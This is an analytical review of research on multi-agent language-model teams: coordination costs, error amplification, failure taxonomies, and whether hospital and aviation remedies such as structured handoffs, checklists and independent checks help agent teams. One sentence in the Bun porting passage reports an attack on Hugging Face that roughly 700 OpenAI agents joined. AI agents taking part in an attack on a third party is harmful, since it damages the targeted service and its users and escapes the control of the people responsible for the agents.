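### The cost of coordination

Kim and colleagues measure coordination overhead by counting turns, the exchanges of reasoning and response in a run:

overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns

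| Structure | Average turns | Overhead | Trace-level error factor | Average success on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | – | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Averaged over such different tasks, three of the four kinds of team did about as well as one agent but took several times as many turns. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns with the formula 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. This gives about 69 turns for a team of six and about 157 for a team of ten. The researchers infer that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four.

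The formula comes from averages for a few structures of similar size, so it is a weak basis for predicting how larger teams will perform. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven.

Coordination also changed the kinds of errors agents made. Single agents lost track of facts they had already established at a rate of 16–25%, compared with 8.3% in centralized teams, where the orchestrator brought the facts together. Teams also made errors that a lone agent can't make, such as misreading a teammate's message or disagreeing about who had which task. These errors occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

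### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues report that every configuration had the same tools and an equal budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per run. But the paper's step limits suggest that the teams had a larger budget. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a decentralized team could take 27 (three agents each taking three steps in each of three rounds) and a centralized team's workers could take 45.

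Single agents also had 67.7 successes per unit of tokens, compared with 21.5 for centralized teams. Since the two succeeded about equally often, the centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the researchers matched only some of the tokens, such as those spent on reasoning but not those spent on messages.

If the teams did have more computing than the single agent, their losses on PlanCraft look even worse. Their gain on Finance Agent is also harder to interpret, because a single agent allowed 45 steps might have narrowed the gap.

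### Do independent agents make 17 times as many errors?

The first version's abstract states that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. It defines this factor as the team's probability of failure divided by the single agent's, but the numbers can't fit that definition, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average and 17.2 times that would be over 900%. Based on the success rates in the table, centralized teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents, and independent teams failed 1.18 times as often.

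The current version separates two measures. One compares failures on whole tasks. The other, which produced 17.2 and 4.4, analyzes the tokens in the traces, so it describes the text agents write along the way, not how often they deliver a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also report that factual errors rose by only 4.6% among independent agents and fell by an average of 22.7% in the three kinds of team whose agents communicated.

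The two versions also have different results on whether the trace-level factor matters. Both use a statistical model that predicts success from the structure, the base model and the task. In the table, p is the probability of finding an effect at least that large by chance if there were no real effect.

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
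| Variation in success that the model explains | 51% | 37% |
| Amplification does more harm on tasks with more tools | p = 0.007 | p = 0.332 |

In the current version, the factor has no significant effect by itself either, but amplification still did more harm where a single agent already did well (p = 0.022).

The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that errors spread harmlessly. Kim and colleagues gave each structure a single factor across all six benchmarks, so their statistical model had only five values to fit. The five structures also differ in their turns, messages and duplicated work, and five values are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

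In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) derives theorems on error amplification, the penalty for sequential work and the benefit of parallel work, then checks them against published multi-agent benchmarks. The theorems and benchmarks agree only qualitatively, which supports the idea that unchecked errors accumulate but not that they are amplified by a factor of 17.

### When one agent is already good

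According to Kim and colleagues, teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In the first version, the estimated benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.063 − 0.408 × s

where s is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The benefit falls to zero at s = 0.154, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. If this is right, improving the model will gradually remove the reason for using a team.

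The evidence for this finding is weaker than the researchers suggest when they call it their most robust. Once they accounted for the fact that results on the same benchmark aren't independent, the term linking the single agent's score to the number of agents was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The single agent's score itself remained significant (p = 0.004), but this mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team too.

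The better support for the 45% rule comes from the two added benchmarks, where it held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But 45% is only a rough limit. Decentralized teams gained slightly on Workbench even though a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and independent teams did badly on BrowseComp-Plus even though a single agent succeeded only 32% of the time. On PlanCraft, a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time, but the task's strict order of steps would be enough to explain why teams failed there.

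The researchers also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The best teams all scored 48–50%, so the model that did best alone gained least from teamwork. This fits the idea of a ceiling, but the benchmark has 100 questions, and GPT-5.2's gain was only three questions. Newer models have also been released since.

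Kim and colleagues say their statistical model picks the best structure for 87% of the configurations they left out when fitting it. But in the test, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best for all three newer language models.

A developer who can afford a stronger model for only part of a centralized team may get better results by using it for the workers than for the orchestrator. In all three model families, teams set up this way did 2 to 5 points better than teams with the reverse arrangement. But every mixed centralized team did worse than a team running entirely on the stronger model, by 12.6 points on average.

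### Two favorable cases

Anthropic's 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports a much more favorable result for teams. A lead Claude Opus 4 agent sent Claude Sonnet 4 agents to search in parallel. On Anthropic's own evaluation of research tasks, this team scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent. The searching agents used the weaker model, so a better model can't explain the gain.

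Differences in token use might explain differences in performance between teams and single agents. On a test of web searching, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. It also reports that its teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Kim and colleagues cite the 15-fold figure without mentioning that the comparison is with a chat, which makes the gap in token use between teams and single agents look larger than it is.

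The gain may still be real, because a single agent given four times the tokens would have to fit much more into one context and might not use the extra text well. Separate contexts let a developer spend more on a question, which is worthwhile if the answer is valuable enough. But the evaluation doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with the same budget, for example by making several attempts.

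The early versions also had organizational problems. Some started 50 agents for a simple question. In another case, one agent researched the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. These failures came from using a team, since a lone agent can repeat its own searches but can't misunderstand how the work was divided. The finished team still did better overall.

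In July 2026, Jarred Sumner ported Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript, with about 50 agent workflows and one engineer. A port that large suits a team because agents can move much of the code in parallel and test it against the program's existing behavior. But there is no single-agent baseline, so we can't tell how much of the result was due to teamwork and how much to the model, the tests or the engineer. The attack on Hugging Face that month, which roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined, also shows that agents can work together on a large scale, but it has no single-agent baseline either.

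### Comparisons with equal budgets

Studies that give single agents and teams equal budgets mostly favor single agents. Tran and Kiela, whose argument about lost information applies to an agent with the full context, also compared the two experimentally. With equal reasoning budgets, single agents did as well as or better than teams on questions that require linking several facts.

Ishfaq and Melo, reviewing earlier work, also conclude that simpler baselines generally win at matched cost. For example, Agentless, which uses a model in a fixed series of steps to repair software, was among the best open-source systems on a set of real bugs and cost less than the alternatives. Best-of-N sampling, in which one model answers N times and the system picks the best answer, often matched or beat teams with the same budget.

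The results for debate are similar. Smit and colleagues (2023), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that debating agents did not reliably do better than a single model that answers several times and keeps its most common answer. Much of debate's apparent benefit can come from generating more answers.

Most of these studies used questions or bugs that one agent could handle in one context, which favors the single agent. They are good evidence against using a team for such tasks, but weak evidence about projects too large for one context. *CooperBench* has the same limitation, because one agent could do both jobs.

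### Will better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all the failures in MAST. They argue that many of these failures come from how teams are organized, not from the limits of individual agents. They also argue that even organizations of sophisticated people can fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed, citing the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984).

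To support the first premise, they point to changes in ChatDev's prompts and workflow that raised its success by up to 15.6% with the same model. This shows that design matters, but not that the model matters less, since a better model in the old design might have raised success just as much. The failure labels don't show that either, because a lone agent could have produced more than half of the labeled failures.

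The accidents at Piper Alpha, Texas City and elsewhere support the second premise well, but its implications for agents are less clear. No one person could have run Piper Alpha, so its owners had to make the organization work, but a developer whose team of agents fails at writing Sudoku programs can give the job to a single agent instead.

Even granting both premises, the conclusion is modest, because it would be true if just one of the 14 failure modes survived. It doesn't follow that better models would leave most failures in place. Capable people in a badly designed organization still fail, but probably less often than others would, because they notice gaps and work around them. A more capable tester might likewise ask to see the shopkeeper's own sales file.

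MAST gives mixed evidence on whether better models reduce failures. Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT on 100 programming tasks with GPT-4o and again with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about nine months later. GPT-4o had 39% fewer design failures and substantially fewer coordination failures, so a newer model doesn't always fail less. But MetaGPT's developers had tested it on GPT models, and it may simply have suited GPT-4o. The labels may also have favoured GPT-4o, because OpenAI's o1 labelled the traces and AI judges tend to be lenient toward weaker models from their own company.

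MAST's data also includes 100 MetaGPT runs on each of two open-weight models, CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion). Ishfaq and Melo report coordination failures in at least 86 of the CodeLlama runs and 31 of the Qwen2.5-Coder runs, compared with 47 for Claude. These counts are minimums because the extract they used may not contain every run. Going from a very weak model to a fairly capable one seems to prevent many coordination failures, but after that, general ability no longer predicts the number of failures.

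Later work found that some failures persist in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found incorrect verification in most of the failed runs of three newer models, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still didn't contact others who held documents they needed. On the *CooperBench* tasks, however, pairs trailed a single agent by much less with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5, though a better tool for sharing code may explain part of the improvement.

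Better models can narrow the gap between a team and a single agent, whichever does better. Teams do worse than one agent in *CooperBench*, and a better model may reduce that shortfall. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* reports that the benefit of using a team shrinks as models improve and the single agent catches up. A developer who upgrades the model should therefore test the single agent again before redesigning the team.

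### Which failures should shrink

A more capable model can use the information in its context better, but it can't use a fact that isn't there. The failure modes in MAST can be sorted roughly on this basis, using the October 2025 shares:

| Failure modes | Share | What would reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeyed task or role, repeated steps, not knowing when to stop, stopping too early, drifting off the task, acting against one's own reasoning, ignoring another agent's input | 70% | Mainly a more capable model |
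| Missing or incorrect verification | 17% | A more capable model, if it has the right requirements and doesn't share the author's mistake |
| Lost history and conversation resets | 5% | Larger contexts and better software |
| Withheld information and unasked questions | 8% | Giving agents the information, or making them better at judging what others know |

The first group is the largest because it contains the failures that an agent could avoid using only what it has already read. Whether an agent obeys a requirement in its context, for example, depends on the agent's competence. But the sorting overstates what better models could fix, because some of these failures start with a poor handoff or a rigid turn-taking rule.

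The last group is probably larger in practice than in MAST, where one agent could often do the whole task. A more capable agent can help with these failures too, but only in the right role. In the shopkeeper's team, a better planner might have included the date format, while a better coder would not have helped. To include such details reliably, the planner would have to predict which ones matter to agents whose work it can't see. Some details also become important only after the work has begun.

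As models improve, verification could improve less than the individual agents do. More accurate models tend to share more errors, so a team running on better models may make fewer mistakes overall while its checker misses a larger share of them.

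## Do the remedies used in human organizations work for agent teams?

Hospitals and airlines have worked for decades on the kinds of failure that agent teams now show. They have standardized handoffs, settled who has the final say, added independent checks and trained people to speak up. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on thousands of patients. The tests on agents are much smaller, and often the people who designed a remedy also tested it.

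### Structured handoffs

When junior doctors change shifts, the outgoing doctors brief the incoming ones on each patient. I-PASS is a routine for these briefings. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (what might go wrong and what to do about it) and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers recorded errors for six months, introduced the program over the next six, then recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

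| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

The rate of harm that better handoffs could not have affected stayed steady, which makes it less likely that the later patients were just healthier. But the study had no hospitals without the program for comparison. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one, they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions even though handoffs had improved there too, but the rise may be due to chance. The program also included a workshop, role-play and feedback from senior doctors, so we can't tell how much the five-part form contributed.

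Results elsewhere are less clear. After an orthopedic department adopted I-PASS, 70% of the staff who answered a survey thought communication and safety had improved. Yet *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* found no significant change in readmissions, infections or blood clots among about 2,000 patients. Those outcomes also depend on many things besides handoffs. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* lists the difficulty of getting staff to follow the routine as its most evident limitation.

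Agents have less trouble with that, because software can reject a message that leaves a field empty. It is harder to make sure that the fields hold what the receiver needs. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) measured how much survived a handoff between agents in different formats. The facts needed for the task nearly always did, at rates of 96% or more. Markers that qualify those facts, such as who owns something or how certain it is, survived less reliably:

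| Handoff format | Markers kept, GPT-5-mini | Markers kept, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 97.6% | 78.1% |
| Compressed free text | 91.6% | 88.5% |
| Instruction to preserve the markers | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| Template with sections | 98.4% | 94.9% |
| Fixed schema | 93.8% | 83.4% |

A template with sections did best or tied for best with both models. The strictest format, the fixed schema, did worse than free text with GPT-5-mini, perhaps because a doubt is easier to express in a sentence than in a schema field.

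Structured messages can also replace one kind of failure with another. In *CypherMAS* (2026), agents must get a coded message to whichever agent can decode it. Agents using a fixed schema can fail by filling in the fields wrongly, while those using free text can fail by wording a request badly or misreading a reply. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) reports gains of 2.4 with partly structured messages and 4.3 with fully structured ones, but these appear to come from tuning the agents' prompts under each format, so they don't show the effect of structure alone.

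HyperAgent's Planner already uses a standard format for messages to other agents, with separate fields for background and the request. Cemri and colleagues found that the Navigator still withheld a possible fix. The format conveyed the Planner's request but did not prompt the Navigator to report anything else. I-PASS includes such a prompt, requiring the doctor going home to mention what might go wrong even if nobody asks.

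The receiver's summary may be the part most worth copying. If the shopkeeper's coder had replied that it would read 03/04 as 4 March, the planner could have corrected it. The closest test is AgentAsk, where asking questions at handoffs raised scores modestly, an encouraging result. But the receiver has to notice a gap before it can ask about it, whereas a summary can expose a mistake that the receiver doesn't know it has made.

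### Clear roles and a final say

People tend to do somewhat worse at their jobs when their roles are unclear. A meta-analysis by Tubre and Collins (2000) found a modest correlation, about −0.2, between unclear roles and performance. Part of this correlation may arise because people who struggle at work also feel less sure of their role.

Cemri and colleagues tried to stop ChatDev's chief product officer agent from ending discussions too early. They rewrote the prompts to give the CEO authority to make final decisions and end conversations, and to tell the other roles whom they reported to. They also tried a redesigned workflow, and tested both versions on 32 small programming tasks and on HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises.

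| Version of ChatDev | 32 programming tasks | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New role prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| Redesigned workflow | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The published gains of 9.4% and 15.6% are therefore percentage points. In relative terms, success on the 32 tasks rose by 37.5% and 62.5%. Both measures make the gains sound larger than they are, because the original version completed 8 tasks and the new versions completed 11 and 13. Even if each new version solved every task that the original had solved, three extra successes could easily be luck (p = 0.25), and five would fall just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.06).

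Besides changing the agents' authority, the new prompts told the testing agent to look for special cases and not to settle for superficial ones. That instruction alone could have produced the three extra successes. Cemri and colleagues say that neither change amounts to a substantial improvement.

Some other evidence suggests that hierarchy helps. Huang and colleagues deliberately introduced mistakes into some agents' output and compared three team structures. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two, as Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues report in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). In the debates at Virginia Tech, however, explicit roles had no detectable effect.

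Giving one team member the final say can also discourage the others from objecting. Aviation researchers use the term "authority gradient" for a difference in rank or experience steep enough to stop people from communicating, as it may have been in the Tenerife cockpit. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, expect something similar among agents. A capable agent may overestimate what a weaker one can do, and the weaker one may accept the task because its training favors following instructions. Giving one agent the final say can settle conflicts, but the human evidence suggests that the others should have a way to object.

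### Independent checking

A second person's check is most useful when the first person hasn't influenced it, but in practice the first person often has. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine to children in hospital. Where the rules required a second nurse to check, only about 1% of doses received an independent check. For more than 90%, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second nurse's answer. Required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

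Developers can isolate a checking agent by leaving the reasoning behind the work out of its context, which is much easier than isolating a nurse in a hospital. The tests so far have mostly measured the effects of other changes, such as adding a checker or allowing more attempts.

ChatDev's redesigned workflow is an example. The main text of the paper describes the change as an added check against the task's overall goal. The appendix describes a loop in which the team revises the work until the chief technology officer agent confirms that it satisfies all the reviews, up to a maximum number of rounds. The redesign therefore adds a check, gives one agent the final say, and lets the team try again, and any of these changes could explain the five extra successes.

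The same researchers ran a more careful test on AG2, with 200 school mathematics problems and six repetitions. The original team was a student agent and an assistant that could run code. The researchers tested two changes. The first gave this team a clearer prompt with instructions to verify the solution before answering. The second replaced the team with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. The verifier had to wait for both solutions, and only it could end the conversation.

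| Team | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| New prompt with self-check | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Separate verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4o, the new prompt and the separate verifier each helped significantly. With GPT-4, only the new prompt did, and the verifier's small gain could easily be chance (p = 0.4). A team that checked its own work therefore did at least as well as one with an independent checker. However, the new prompt and the verifier's prompt also included instructions on what to answer if a problem lacked necessary data, so checking may not account for the whole gain.

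Vijayaraghavan and colleagues argue for the opposite approach, in which no agent may approve its own work. All five work for Isotopes AI, and they evaluated the company's own product, a "team of rivals" that analyzes financial data for paying customers. A planner defines what a correct result must look like, and the user approves the plan. Other agents then write and run the code, and critics can veto the result and send it back. The coding agents and critics run on models from different companies to make shared mistakes less likely.

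Of 522 customer sessions, 130 passed the critics at the first attempt and 351 succeeded after one or more retries. Users rejected the result in the remaining 41. The company reports this as a 92.1% success rate and says that the critics cut the error rate from 75% to 7.9%. But the 75% is the share of sessions in which a critic rejected the first attempt, while the 7.9% is the share in which a user rejected the result. Critics may have rejected some correct work, which the researchers acknowledge they couldn't measure, and users may have accepted some wrong totals.

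A small controlled test is more informative. It compared a single agent with a team at matching nine invoices against a company's expense records and finding a $40 discrepancy. The single agent got it right in 6 of 10 attempts and the team in 18 of 20. With so few attempts, a gap this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The team also took 4.2 minutes on average, while the single agent took one to two minutes and could have used the extra time for more attempts.

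Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also asked the single agent to verify its own answer, and in three of five trials it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. They conclude that self-checking lowers accuracy, but they tested it only on trials in which the first answer was right, so it could not have raised accuracy. AG2's results are better evidence because they include problems that the agents would otherwise have got wrong.

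These experiments suggest that a checker can help, but they don't yet show that its independence is the reason. The main support for independent checkers is still the evidence that models share errors.

### Checklists

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues tested a 19-item checklist that surgical teams went through aloud, with items such as confirming the patient's identity and introducing themselves to one another. Urbach and colleagues (2014) then studied what happened when hospitals across Ontario adopted surgical checklists.

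| | Eight countries, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0%, 7.0% | 3.86%, 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Ontario's results are compatible with a modest reduction in deaths but not with the halving seen in 2009. Its hospitals had fewer deaths and complications to begin with, so the checklist had less room to reduce them. How hospitals introduced the checklist may also matter. Those in the first study had chosen to take part and received help from the researchers, while Ontario's had to report how often they used the list. They reported using it almost every time, but a completed form doesn't show that the team had the conversation it was meant to prompt. Both studies compared outcomes before and after the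 checklist was introduced, so other changes in care could have affected either result.

AG2's new prompt was partly a checklist, since it told the agents to verify each step and write down the result. This suggests that a list can help an agent that would otherwise skip a step. But the checkers in MAST's traces often did superficial checks even when their prompts asked for thorough ones, and an agent can write that it has tested the special cases without doing so. For some items, a developer can use ordinary software instead of relying on the agent's word. For example, software can confirm that a program passes its tests before the team delivers it, though not that the tests reflect what the shopkeeper wanted.

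### Training to speak up

Airlines began teaching crew resource management (CRM) around 1980, after accidents such as Tenerife. CRM trains junior crew members to voice doubts and captains to ask for those doubts and consider them. It also teaches other skills, such as dividing up work in an emergency. O'Connor and colleagues (2008) combined the results of earlier evaluations and found that the training had a large effect on crews' attitudes and behavior. Its effect on accidents is much harder to establish, because crashes are rare and aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control improved over the same years.

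The flight engineer at Tenerife had a doubt and needed the confidence to press it. An agent told to dissent doesn't need confidence, but it will probably object even if it has no doubt. Its objection is a sign of error only if it objects more often when the answer is wrong. If it objects every time, the other agents have to judge its argument on the merits.

This may be why the dissenters that Li and colleagues appointed helped GPT-4.1 teams but badly hurt Gemini-2.5-Flash teams. The Gemini teams were usually right, so a dissenter could turn many more right answers into wrong ones. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found a related problem in human groups, where people assigned to play devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than people who really disagreed.

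A narrower instruction seems safer. Li and colleagues had every agent share facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong, which greatly improved the performance of GPT-4.1 teams. Huang and colleagues let agents challenge one another's output and, in another setup, added a reviewing agent. According to Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, these methods made up for as much as 96.4% of the errors or lost performance when faulty agents were present. The researchers had introduced those faults themselves, which may have made them easier to spot.

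CRM also trains the captain, but instructing an agent to dissent does nothing equivalent for the orchestrator. A developer could make up for this by having the software stop the work until the orchestrator has answered the objection. The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators raised their doubts only by email, where nobody had to resolve them.

### Google DeepMind's proposal for delegation

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw on the same organizational research to propose rules for agents that delegate work to other agents and to people, often across company boundaries. Under "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, it must keep dividing the task until someone can verify each part. When agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B must check C's work and remains responsible to A for it. At certain points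 in a long chain, an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask a person to renew its authority.

Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to question more of what they are told. They argue that current models comply with almost anything that doesn't break a safety rule, and so have a very wide "zone of indifference", management theorists' term for the range of orders that people carry out without thinking about them. As a result, each agent in a long chain may pass on a slightly mistaken request.

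This is a design, and the paper doesn't test whether teams that follow it fail less. Some of its parts resemble things that others have tested:

| Proposal | Nearest test on agents |
|---|---|
| Define each agent's role and limits | ChatDev's new role prompts, with three more successes in 32 tasks |
| Agree on checks before the work begins | The "team of rivals", which didn't test this part separately |
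| Question unclear requests | *DRIFT-BENCH*, where asking helped with some kinds of task and hurt with others |
| Use payments, deposits and reputation to reward good work | Only a loosely related one, in which promising agents a payoff did not significantly reduce switches to wrong answers |

In contract-first decomposition, dividing a task further makes each part easier to check but creates more handoffs, and every part can pass its check while the whole is wrong. The shopkeeper's program met the plan it was tested against. Someone would still need to compare the finished program with the original request.

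### What the remedies cost

The I-PASS program added almost no time to handoffs, which lasted 2.4 minutes per patient before it and 2.5 minutes after, although the training took several hours. Remedies usually add more overhead in agent teams, because every question, review and retry requires another call to a model.

In the "team of rivals", 392 sessions needed retries, which used 38.6% of the credits that customers spent on those sessions. The retries added about 63% to the cost of the first attempts and about 28% to the running time. The hardest 28% of these sessions used 68% of the credits spent on retries. The last critic in the sequence reviewed 48 sessions that still had problems and rescued 7, so another critic of the same kind would probably add delay but very little benefit.

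Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that agents do simple, low-risk tasks directly, because negotiating and checking could take more effort than the work is worth. For risky tasks, they want minimum checks that no one can skip. Otherwise, agents that compete on price or speed would have a reason to leave out slow or expensive checks.

Checks can also become less useful while taking as much work as before. People who receive constant warnings, many of them false, start to ignore them (alarm fatigue). Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who oversee agents may begin to approve requests by habit if they receive too many. This could happen with the "team of rivals", which requires its user to approve every plan before work starts. Agents don't tire, but their checks can be superficial from the start. Developers can test both human and agent checkers by occasionally inserting a known error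 and seeing whether they catch it.

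## How far does the parallel with human organizations hold?

Failures that look alike can have different causes, and a remedy for one cause may not work on another. The parallel between agent teams and human organizations can therefore be weak or strong. In its weakest form, both show the same symptom. In a stronger form, the same mechanism produces the symptom in both, and in the strongest, the same remedy also reduces it.

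Suppose a human planner had left the date format out of the shopkeeper's plan, as the agent planner did. The symptom would be the same. The mechanism would also be the same if both planners assumed that the coder knew the format, but not if the human planner forgot it while rushing to catch a train. The remedy would be the same if asking the coder to repeat the plan back exposed the omission in both cases.

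Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, give a formula that can serve as the remedy test. They call an organizational principle H constructive if, averaged over a set of tasks, an agent system S performs better with it than with a baseline principle H₀:

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

A principle from human organizations can improve the performance of agent teams for reasons that have nothing to do with people. For example, a message template might help agents only because software can read it more easily. An improvement therefore supports the parallel only if the remedy works in the same way in both settings.

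| Failure | Same symptom? | Same mechanism? | Same remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information lost at handoffs | Yes. A crucial fact stayed with the people or agents who had it, both at Piper Alpha and in the failed AppWorld logins. | Partly. Senders of both kinds misjudge what the receiver knows, but people also forget, and agents lose text that software has cut. | Partly. Hospitals recorded fewer errors after adopting structured handoffs, and questions at handoffs modestly raised agents' scores. |
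| Role confusion | Yes. *CooperBench* agents duplicated work and left promises unkept, and neither controller took charge of the Black Hawks. | Partly. Both fail over work that nobody clearly owns, but no experiment here shows agents holding back because others could act. | Unclear. Clear roles have only a modest link with people's performance, and ChatDev's gain from new role prompts could be luck. |
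| Failed verification | Yes. Agents approved a broken chess program, and NASA's checks missed the wrong units before launch. | Partly. Checkers of both kinds share blind spots with authors, but people may also notice an error and hesitate to correct a superior. | Unclear. Required double-checks by nurses had no significant link with fewer errors, and AG2's separate verifier did no better than self-checking. |
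| Premature consensus | Yes. Groups of both kinds overlook facts that only one member knows. | Partly. Both dwell on facts that everyone knows, but rank can silence people, and nobody has established why agents defer. | Partly. Training people to speak up changes their behavior, and a fact-sharing routine greatly helped GPT-4.1 teams, but these are different remedies. |

Agent teams and human organizations can easily show the same symptoms, because failures such as duplicated work have many possible causes. In *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (2025), agents had to help victims in a simulated rescue. Teams running on two small models duplicated work and misjudged which jobs were finished, while in the best team one agent assigned the remaining victims to the other. A badly briefed human rescue crew might make the same mistakes, but that similarity alone wouldn't show why either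 group failed.

### The case for the parallel

Cemri and colleagues argue that designing a good agent team requires understanding organizations. Besides Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, they cite research by Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin on high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, which do dangerous work with very few accidents.

Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and whose steps follow one another too quickly for anyone to contain a failure. Researchers of high-reliability organizations replied that careful design and training can largely prevent these accidents. Cemri and colleagues need only the point on which both sides agree, that structure matters for people, but neither side studied agents.

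An agent team that passes results along automatically resembles the fast-moving systems Perrow described, since a false claim can reach every agent before a person checks it. But unlike the operators of a chemical plant, a developer can often pause the team or rerun the whole task.

Alistair Reid and three colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the failures of agent teams often mirror those of human teams but can be more common. They give two main reasons. An agent's abilities are uneven, so it may solve an expert-level problem and then fail at something trivial. Other agents also tend to accept its output without the quick sanity check that a person might make.

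In their example, a forecasting agent at an invented manufacturer analyzes the market well but misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books the trucks.

In their guide to analyzing risks, Reid and his colleagues did not measure how often people and agents fail. The few direct comparisons favor people. Human groups did better than GPT-4.1 teams at pooling facts divided among their members, and human pairs did much better than agent pairs on *CooperBench*. But people's sanity checks don't always prevent failure. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost even though its navigators had noticed that their data looked wrong.

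### A rival comparison with computer networks

Computers that share a job over a network, known as a distributed system, have no psychology, yet they fail in some of the same ways as teams of agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) identifies four things that agents and networked computers have in common: each works from its own partial information, communicates by messages, works at the same time as others, and makes errors. As a result, members of either kind of system can act on outdated information or overwrite one another's work.

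The researchers tested a standard result from computing, Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel, n workers can speed it up by at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

By Amdahl's law, five workers can finish a job at most 3.6 times as fast as one worker when 90% of the work can be done in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast when 20% can. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested teams of one to five agents on sets of 20 programming subtasks, each assigned in advance. Teams gained most when 18 of the subtasks were independent and almost nothing when 16 depended on one another. Even on the most parallel sets, the typical speedup was about 2.2, significantly below the law's limit, mainly because of the teams running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. When agents chose their own subtasks, they also ran into conflicting edits and communication overhead, as theory predicts.

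Some of the resemblance between agent teams and human organizations may come simply from dividing work. Any group of people, agents or ordinary computers can duplicate work or combine incompatible parts when each member has only partial information. But computers usually exchange messages in fixed formats, and engineers can often define the possible faults in advance. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that agents write in ordinary language, which others can misread, and that their errors can be errors of meaning. Human groups are probably the better comparison when an agent misreads a handoff or gives a persuasive wrong answer, while computer networks are probably the better comparison when agents are waiting on a locked file.

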